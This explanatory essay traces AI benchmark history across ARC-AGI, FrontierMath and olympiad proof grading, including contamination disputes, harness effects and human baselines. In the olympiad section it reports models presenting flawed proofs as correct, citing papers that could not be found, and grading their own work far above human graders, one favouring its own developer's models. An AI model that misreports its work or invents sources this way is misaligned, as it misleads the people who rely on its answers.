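OpenAI had trained o3-preview on ARC tasks, and ARC Prize has described the amount in two ways. In December it wrote that OpenAI had used 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 tasks. In April, its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) described the amount as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that means the 800 public tasks, OpenAI used 600, at least 200 of them from the public evaluation set. The scores of 82.8% and 91.5% would then partly reflect tasks the model had already seen.

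Neither version affects the semi-private scores directly. The rules also allow training on the training set, which Chollet published for that purpose. But the people in the comparison had not practised on hundreds of similar puzzles, and the test was designed to make such practice useless. When ARC Prize published the scores, it had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not say how much the training helped.

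Even with 1,024 samples, o3 missed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, and ARC Prize described the ones it missed as straightforward for people. Chollet saw this as a sign of "fundamental differences with human intelligence". The average person misses far more tasks than that, so his argument depends on which tasks o3 failed, not how many. The failures are evidence that o3 solves puzzles differently from people, but not that its method is worse.

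The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-1, where it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium score is slightly low because the model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks and ARC Prize counted the rest as wrong. On ARC-AGI-2, which had come out in March, the model scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium.

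The released model could also process images, used less test-time compute and had further tuning for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, though its training data probably included some of them in public text. Because so much changed at once, the drop from 75.7% to 53% does not show how much of the earlier score came from ARC training and how much from test-time compute.

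The highest effort setting might have helped separate the two, but o3 often timed out or failed to respond. It answered only 37 of the 100 semi-private tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks. Its score on all 100 would be about 30% if it had failed every missing task and about 93% if it had solved them all.

The 82% is not a fair estimate either, because the 37 answers came mostly from easier puzzles. The tasks that came back first had the highest accuracy, and weaker models were less likely to solve the ones that never came back. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard. On ARC-AGI-2, the same setting returned answers for 15 of 120 tasks, and one was correct.

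### ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to 95%

Chollet and colleagues had begun work on the second version in late 2021 to fix serious flaws in the first. Entries to the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search. Four competitions had also used the same 100 private tasks and given entrants about 10,000 scores on them, and each score leaked a little information about the tasks.

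ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines more ideas in each task. A puzzle may apply several rules at once, or make each step depend on the result of the last. Some tasks define their own symbols. In one, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and the solver must colour each remaining shape to match the rectangle with the same number of holes.

ARC Prize also tested people much more thoroughly. It recruited 407 members of the public, who received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. Between two and ten people attempted each task in the final evaluation sets, and at least two of them solved it. ARC Prize therefore describes the test as fully solvable by humans, although this doesn't mean a typical person could solve every task. Participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted.

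In December 2024, Chollet expected o3 to score under 30% on the new test even with heavy computation, and "a smart human" to score above 95% without training. The released o3 scored 3%, even lower than he had suggested. The ARC Prize foundation argued on its web page for the test, *ARC-AGI-2*, that more computation would not be enough and that progress needed new methods.

The scores then rose quickly. In November 2025 a team from NVIDIA won that year's competition with 24% at 20 cents per task, using a small model, artificial training puzzles and further training on each task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% at 81 cents per task. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per task, with a harness, which is software around the model that made it repeatedly check and improve its answers. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%, according to OpenAI, and every other model scored in the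 same comparison reached at least 89%. Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

Developers do not publish their methods in detail, so it is hard to tell whether ARC Prize was right that success required new methods. ARC Prize suspects that part of the gain came from practice. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. This could produce millions of puzzles. As evidence, Chollet and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* that a Gemini 3 model, while solving a puzzle, wrote that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. This is the standard ARC colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor any colours.

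The example shows that the model knew the ARC format, which is unsurprising for a public test from 2019, but not that Google had trained the model on millions of artificial puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect or tell whether it was deliberate.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A high score may also hide the kind of rule a model used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested the released o3 and two other models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around ideas such as "inside and outside". They asked each model for both the answer and the rule behind it, and compared the results with those of people from an earlier study.

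When the grids were written as digits, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles at medium effort, against 73% for people. But when the researchers read the rules o3 gave in a similar run, where it could also use Python, about 27% of its correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

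The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people saw colours and could not have used the numbers. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave alongside correct answers. When the models worked from images, o3's score fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could use Python. At least part of that fall came from poor vision, since the models gave the intended rule more often than the right grid.

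*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had understood a rule by giving them ten test grids for each task instead of one or a few. It used 1,600 newly generated tasks, which no model could have seen in training. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model solved all ten grids on even 24% of the tasks. If the best model's correct answers had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten grids on only about 1% of the tasks, so it applied some rules dependably and others erratically. The study tested only models that anyone can download, so the result does not show how GPT-6 Astra would do.

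### ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out by trial and error what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are and how to win, then use what it has learned on later, harder levels. The games are turn-based, so speed does not matter.

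When ARC Prize launched the test on 25 March 2026, it wrote in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%". The two percentages measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The 0.26% is an average efficiency score.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each public game. All ten players completed one of them, but only 2 of 14 completed another. The listed results add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. The unpublished games are harder, so an average person would score well below 100%. Many people still did far better than the best model of March 2026, which scored 0.5%. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

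### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because ARC Prize wants to measure how quickly a system learns from experience. For each completed level,

level score = (baseline human actions ÷ the model's actions)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 10 gets 100%, one that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 would get 1%. Squaring the ratio of the baseline to the model's action count keeps a model from scoring much by trying everything. ARC Prize stops a run once the model has used five times the baseline on a level, when success would score only 4%.

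Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the second and third, and fails the rest. It scores (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) ÷ 15 = 15%, although it completed three of the five levels. Models with very low scores at the launch could therefore have completed some levels.

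The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median player, after finding that the old baseline could depend on luck. In one game, an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution, however well someone played afterwards. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

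The median covers only the people who completed the level, so it is a stricter standard than the median of everyone who played.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for it, each using a different harness. The harness here controls what the model remembers from one move to the next.

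| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness that keeps the reasoning state | Cost, standard harness | Cost, harness that keeps the reasoning state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

OpenAI had explained the problem in July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Under the official harness, its models lost their private reasoning after every action. They could see their past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, they also lost the oldest moves. A person in that position would have to work out the game again on every turn from the moves and notes that remained.

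OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, kept its reasoning and summarised older material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of harness. In its tests, Astra scored 96.7% with its memory intact and no reasoning effort, so remembering what it had learned mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

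ARC Prize chose a minimal harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and the foundation believes that a general intelligence should cope with them. It had also seen how much a specially built harness could inflate a score. On one public game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the skill in the first game had come from the people who designed the harness.

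Astra's case is different because the settings are general features that any customer can use, and OpenAI says they do not target ARC-AGI-3. People also remember their own thoughts while they play. The scores near 99% therefore seem fairer for comparing Astra with people, but a comparison between models requires the same harness. OpenAI's launch table set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%.

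With its reasoning retained and effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even winning models to need far more exploration than people. It found that once a leading model works out how a game is played, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

Astra still cost far more than a person. Its 99.9% run averaged about $340 per game over the 55 semi-private games. Human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it.

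### Two readings of the sequence

| Version | Released | Early score of a leading model | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% | 64% on average, public evaluation set |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3) | 95.0% | 66% of attempted test grids |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | 42% of attempts completed, public games |

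This history can be read as a series of temporary gaps between people and models. The first version lasted five years, the second about a year and a half, and the third a little over five months. Anyone who took either the 3% or the 0.5% as a sign of a lasting limit would have been wrong. After Astra's release, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

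The other reading is that each new version exposed a weakness that high scores on the previous one had hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so the first score was a very poor guide to how well it could handle unfamiliar problems in general. The harness caused part of that gap, but even with its memory intact, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester on the public games.

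ARC Prize chooses tasks that people can do and current models cannot, so a low score at launch is partly a product of the selection. It proves that such tasks exist but doesn't show that they are common. Rising scores are also limited as evidence, because developers can practise on a format once it is public. Still, Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to attribute to practice than the scores on the first two versions, since ARC Prize deliberately made the unpublished games different from the public ones. The gap between people and models at each launch supports the second reading as a warning about any single test, but how quickly the gaps closed supports the first reading as a forecast, at least for short, self-contained problems.

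ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it did not call Astra an AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not think they represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. "We lack evidence to call this AGI yet", Knoop wrote. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long criticized claims made for language models, reached a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He was impressed that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of each game, but thought the key question was how robust this ability is outside such tests.

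In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is next considering tests of whether AI can improve itself and produce open-ended innovations. Neither is easy for ordinary people, which suggests that tasks that fit Chollet's description are becoming harder to find.

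## FrontierMath, from a disputed 25% to near-perfect scores

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. The problems require long, exact reasoning and a great deal of knowledge, whereas ARC-AGI puzzles require almost no knowledge. At launch, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored more than 25%. It then came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the answers.

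*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that more than 60 mathematicians helped write its problems. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with a definite answer that a program could check, such as a large whole number or a matrix. Reviewers looked for shortcuts and aimed to keep the chance of a correct blind guess below 1%. Epoch AI tested six models, including o1-preview and GPT-4o. The models could run Python code and correct themselves before answering, but none solved more than 2% of the problems.

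Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers said the problems he saw seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from olympiad problems and that he had no idea how to solve them. Epoch AI sorts the problems into tiers. Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 is graduate level and Tier 3 is early research level. In 2025 Epoch AI added 50 harder research problems as Tier 4.

### A problem of medium difficulty

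Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* gives five public samples with solutions. The one in the middle of the difficulty range defines a sequence that starts 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues by the rule

aₙ = 198130309625 aₙ₋₁ + 354973292077 aₙ₋₂ − 427761277677 aₙ₋₃ + 370639957 aₙ₋₄.

The task is to find the smallest prime p that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers.

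In p-adic arithmetic, two numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. For p = 3, the number 27 is therefore closer to 0 than 1 is. Roughly, a sequence is continuous in this sense if close positions always have close values. The powers of 4 are continuous for p = 3 because 4 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. For example, 4³ − 4⁰ = 63 is divisible by 9, and 4⁹ − 4⁰ = 262,143 is divisible by 27. The powers of 2 are not continuous. When divided by 3, they leave a remainder of 2 at odd positions and 1 at even ones, so 2²⁷ is not close to 2⁰ even though 27 is close to 0.

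Each term of the sample sequence is a combination of powers of four numbers, the roots of

x⁴ − 198130309625x³ − 354973292077x² + 427761277677x − 370639957.

For the sequence to extend, all four roots must leave a remainder of 1, like the 4 in the example. The polynomial must then equal (x − 1)⁴ = x⁴ − 4x³ + 6x² − 4x + 1, ignoring multiples of p. Comparing the constant terms shows that p must divide 370639958, which is 2 × 13 × 1453 × 9811. Comparing the x³ terms shows that p must also divide 198130309621, which is 37 × 673 × 811 × 9811. The only prime that divides both is 9811. It also leaves the right remainder when divided by 7, and the other two terms match, so it is the answer.

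A computer can do this arithmetic instantly, but the hard part is seeing that the answer depends on the remainders of the roots. A full solution also has to prove that no other prime works. The checking program checks only the final number, 9811, so a model that guesses the condition gets the same credit as one that proves it.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* raises a similar concern, that many of the problems may follow uninteresting patterns. Its author suspected this because o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 32% with tools but did worse on proof-based contest problems than the author had in ninth grade.

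### Who owned the problems

In a livestream on 20 December 2024, Mark Chen of OpenAI said that every model on the market scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana. Around the same time, Epoch AI first publicly thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark but did not explain what OpenAI had received in return.

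Epoch AI explained OpenAI's role in FrontierMath only after contributors and other researchers had complained. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the statements. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying for the work, though Epoch AI could have told them earlier.

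Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, called the lack of openness a mistake and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A contributor replied that even a written promise would not reassure him much, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that a developer can gain from a test without training on it. A developer that tries many experimental versions of a model on the same problems and keeps the changes that raise the score gradually fits the model to the test.

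Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation. When OpenAI announced the 25% score, nobody outside the company had reproduced it, and there was no finished held-out set to test it on.

### Epoch AI's test of the released o3

On 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3 to customers, Epoch AI reported that the model scored about 10% on FrontierMath, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why its results differ from OpenAI's: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, it may have used more test-time compute, and it tested its models on 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested, because OpenAI had tuned it for products.

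The change of problems can account for only part of the gap. The earlier set was 25% Tier 1, 50% Tier 2 and 25% Tier 3, while the later one was 20%, 40% and 40%. The shares of the first two tiers each fell by a fifth, so a model that scored 25% on the earlier mix would still score at least 20% on the later one, even if it solved no Tier 3 problems. This assumes that the new problems in each tier were about as hard as the old ones.

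Test-time compute probably explains more of the gap. BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3, which matched Epoch AI's. There was a similar gap for o3-mini, which scored 11% at its high setting in Epoch AI's test, while OpenAI had reported 32% with tools. Glazer wrote that the higher figure might come from some combination of extreme compute, tools, a special harness and majority voting. He was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from the model.

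The 25% score was therefore a poor guide to the performance customers could get, but the drop to 10% is not evidence that o3 had learned the answers.

### What the held-out problems show

If the solutions had greatly helped OpenAI's models, the models should score higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

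| Part of the benchmark | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The differences in the two rows go in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval runs from scores about 4 points higher on the held-out problems to scores about 25 points higher on the others, so access to the solutions could have made no difference or quite a large one. In Tier 4, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

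In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the statements of the held-out problems but not the solutions, so it could still have practised on them. In Tier 4, Epoch AI holds back the statements too, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves only 20 problems. A model may also find an answer in public sources. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about, which let it skip much of the intended work.

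Two other results make the suspicion less plausible for the later models. Over two runs in 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were held out. More importantly, other companies' models, which had no access to the private problems, later scored well too. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reached 38% on Tiers 1–3.

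None of this verifies the original 25%. OpenAI never sold the model that achieved it, and Epoch AI had not finished the held-out set at the time.

### A human baseline from eight teams

In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to measure how well people do on FrontierMath. About 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could use the internet, but not generative AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the teams solved 19% on average, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved 22%. Combined, the teams solved 35% of the problems, including all five that o4-mini solved.

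The 35% figure is generous to people, because it gives them the equivalent of eight attempts, as in pass@k. The 19% is probably too low, since no team had an expert in all four advanced subjects. The competition had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than the full benchmark. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the human range rose to between 30% and 52%. But the adjustment is not very reliable, because it also predicted 37% for o4-mini, which had scored only 19% on the full benchmark.

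The time limit may matter most. A team of four or five had less than one person-hour per problem, although Epoch AI says a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model took 5 to 20 minutes. The competition therefore shows that o4-mini could match good mathematicians who had little time, on problems selected partly to suit their knowledge. It doesn't show what specialists could do in a week, and it didn't cover Tier 4.

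### Tier 4 and its faulty answers

Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model in July 2025 solved 6.3% of them and most models solved none. *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) gives the January 2026 score, and the last three scores come from the comparison OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra.

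| Date of result | Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original, with minor fixes |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original, with minor fixes |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | Corrected |
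| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

Epoch AI corrected the benchmark between the results in the fourth and fifth rows. At launch, it had estimated from a second review of a sample that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

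Errors in FrontierMath had been lowering models' scores. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI found a mistake in its grader for one Tier 4 problem that several models had solved. The June corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

The corrections cannot explain the whole rise on Tier 4, though. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected twelve. Even on the extreme assumption that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the seven and would gain credit for all twelve, it would have scored only 30 out of 41, or 73%. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41. Claude Fable 5 solved 36, and its developer, Anthropic, had no access to the private problems.

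The errors probably also made earlier models look more limited than they were. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that models had solved 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once across all its accumulated runs, and it guessed that the models of the time could not get past 70% however often they tried. About 43% of the problems in those tiers later turned out to need correction or removal. These are not necessarily the problems that went unsolved, since not every error makes a problem unsolvable.

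### Problems without an answer key

In January 2026 Epoch AI started a separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, of questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. A program can check proposed solutions to each problem, even though nobody knows a solution in advance. Epoch AI owns this collection itself, and OpenAI is so far the only company to have bought access to the checking programs. Contamination is much less of a worry because there are no known solutions for a model to have memorised.

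GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems when Epoch AI first tested it in March 2026. Later that month Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got it to solve one, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and tried several times to prove. Brian had rated the problem only moderately interesting, but thought a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal. One reader objected that the achievement belonged partly to the people who had found the right prompt. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, could also solve the problem at least some of the time in Epoch AI's standard harness, which answers much of this objection.

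More important results soon followed. In July 2026 AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when one set of polynomial formulas can be undone by another. Roytburg (2026) reported on the reaction in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. In September OpenAI published a proof, found with GPT-6 Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. Julia Stadlmann had lowered the bound to 240 shortly before, after it had stood at 246 for more than a decade.

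*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measures how often models fail, which these successes do not show. It uses 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. By the autumn, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI.

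A percentage on open problems can't be compared with a human baseline as other benchmark scores can, because that baseline is zero by definition. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the 68 open problems, compared with 97.6% of Tier 4, but a mathematician given three days for each open problem would very probably have solved none. Solving one open problem also doesn't make a system superhuman in general. Mathematicians regularly solve open problems, and proving the Brian and Larson conjecture was about the achievement of one good specialist paper. The Jacobian conjecture is different, because mathematicians had failed to settle it for most of a century.

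For finding proofs, "human-level" now understates the best results and is too vague to describe the average ones. The tests also don't measure all mathematical work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on the open problems acknowledges that questions a program can check tend to be concrete and may not call for "theory building", the invention of concepts that later mathematicians use. A human baseline for theory building would be hard to collect, and mathematicians who work without AI are becoming less typical. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

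## Olympiad proofs, where the argument is graded

In an olympiad, people read the whole argument and give it up to seven points, whereas on FrontierMath a program checks only the final answer. When researchers graded reasoning models the olympiad way in March 2025, models that did very well on the AIME earned almost no points. Four months later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and in July 2026 two Chinese systems got full marks.

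### A right answer without a proof

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows how little credit a correct answer can earn. It uses the rows of Pascal's triangle below the top, which are 1, 1; 1, 2, 1; 1, 3, 3, 1; and so on. Each number in a row is raised to the power k, and the sum of the results is divided by how many numbers the row has. The task is to find every k for which this gives a whole number in every row.

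| k | Row 1, 1 | Row 1, 2, 1 | Row 1, 3, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 10/3 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 41 |
| 5 | 1 | 34/3 | 122 |
| 6 | 1 | 22 | 365 |

The table suggests that k must be even, which is correct. Odd k is easy to rule out, because the row 1, 2, 1 gives (2ᵏ + 2) ÷ 3, and 2ᵏ + 2 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3 whenever k is odd. Proving that every even k works is harder, because the claim covers infinitely many rows and no number of examples can prove it.

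In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested QwQ, a model from Alibaba, on this problem. It found the right answer, all even numbers, but then treated the problem as if it called for a single number and submitted 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this habit to training that rewards one checkable final answer. QwQ averaged 0.0 points out of 7 over four attempts.

### Eleven models on the 2025 USA olympiad

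Petrov and colleagues gave the six USAMO problems to reasoning models within hours of the problems' publication, so the first models they tested could not have seen the solutions. Each model tried each problem four times and was told to prove every step. Four graders marked the 264 proofs, with two grading each proof independently. All four had been on a national IMO team or had reached the final stage of selection for one. The USAMO does not publish a marking scheme, so the researchers wrote their own, which gave partial credit for real progress.

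Petrov and colleagues also had three of the models grade the proofs, using the same scheme along with a correct solution and an example of good grading. The scores below are out of 42.

| Model | Human graders | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version* | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3* | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
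| o4-mini* | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3* | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Flash-Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

\* Tested after the first round of grading, so the graders could partly tell which model they were reading.

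None of the six models in the first round reached 5%. Of the five models tested later, Grok 3 also scored below 5%, but the other four scored between 19% and 30%. Three of those four came out after the problems were public, so they may have learned from published solutions. Even the top four earned nearly all their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest.

Faulty logic was the most common error. Models also called essential steps "trivial" and often repeated the same wrong approach in all four attempts. On Problem 2, which asks for a proof that certain polynomials have a root that is not a real number, Google's Flash-Thinking worked through one example with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, then drew a conclusion about all polynomials. The problem is hard because terms can cancel out, as in (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1, which has no x term. This never happens when every root is positive, so the example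 avoided the difficulty.

The models generally calculated well, but the original R1 wrongly ruled out k = 4 on Problem 5 because it computed a sum as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems and papers that the graders could not find.

People who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always presented their answers as correct solutions. Exceptions included two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 reported that it had not solved it. The models also judged finished proofs poorly. o3-mini gave its own work 19.5 points, about 22 times the human graders' score, and Claude 3.7 gave its own work 18.4 points where the human graders gave 1.5. o4-mini's scores were closer to the human graders' but favoured proofs by OpenAI's models.

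### Two gold-medal scores in July 2025

IMO contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Before the exam, the organisers set a marking scheme for each problem. Officials called coordinators then grade the solutions and discuss them with the leaders of the national teams. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (2025) explains this step from his own experience as a coordinator.

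In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems ran for two to three days. In 2025, the company's Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. It solved five problems perfectly and scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems and got the same score. According to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025), no AI system had reached the gold threshold before.

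IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI did not take part in that arrangement and instead had three former IMO medallists grade each proof until all three agreed. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) collects the company's statements.

Google disclosed somewhat more about its method than OpenAI did. Its system explored several solutions in parallel and combined them. Google had trained it by reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI said that its model used no tools or internet access, thought for hours, and was a general reasoning model, not one built for the IMO. It credited the result to new reinforcement learning techniques for hard-to-verify tasks, but did not describe them.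 Neither company revealed how much computation it had used.

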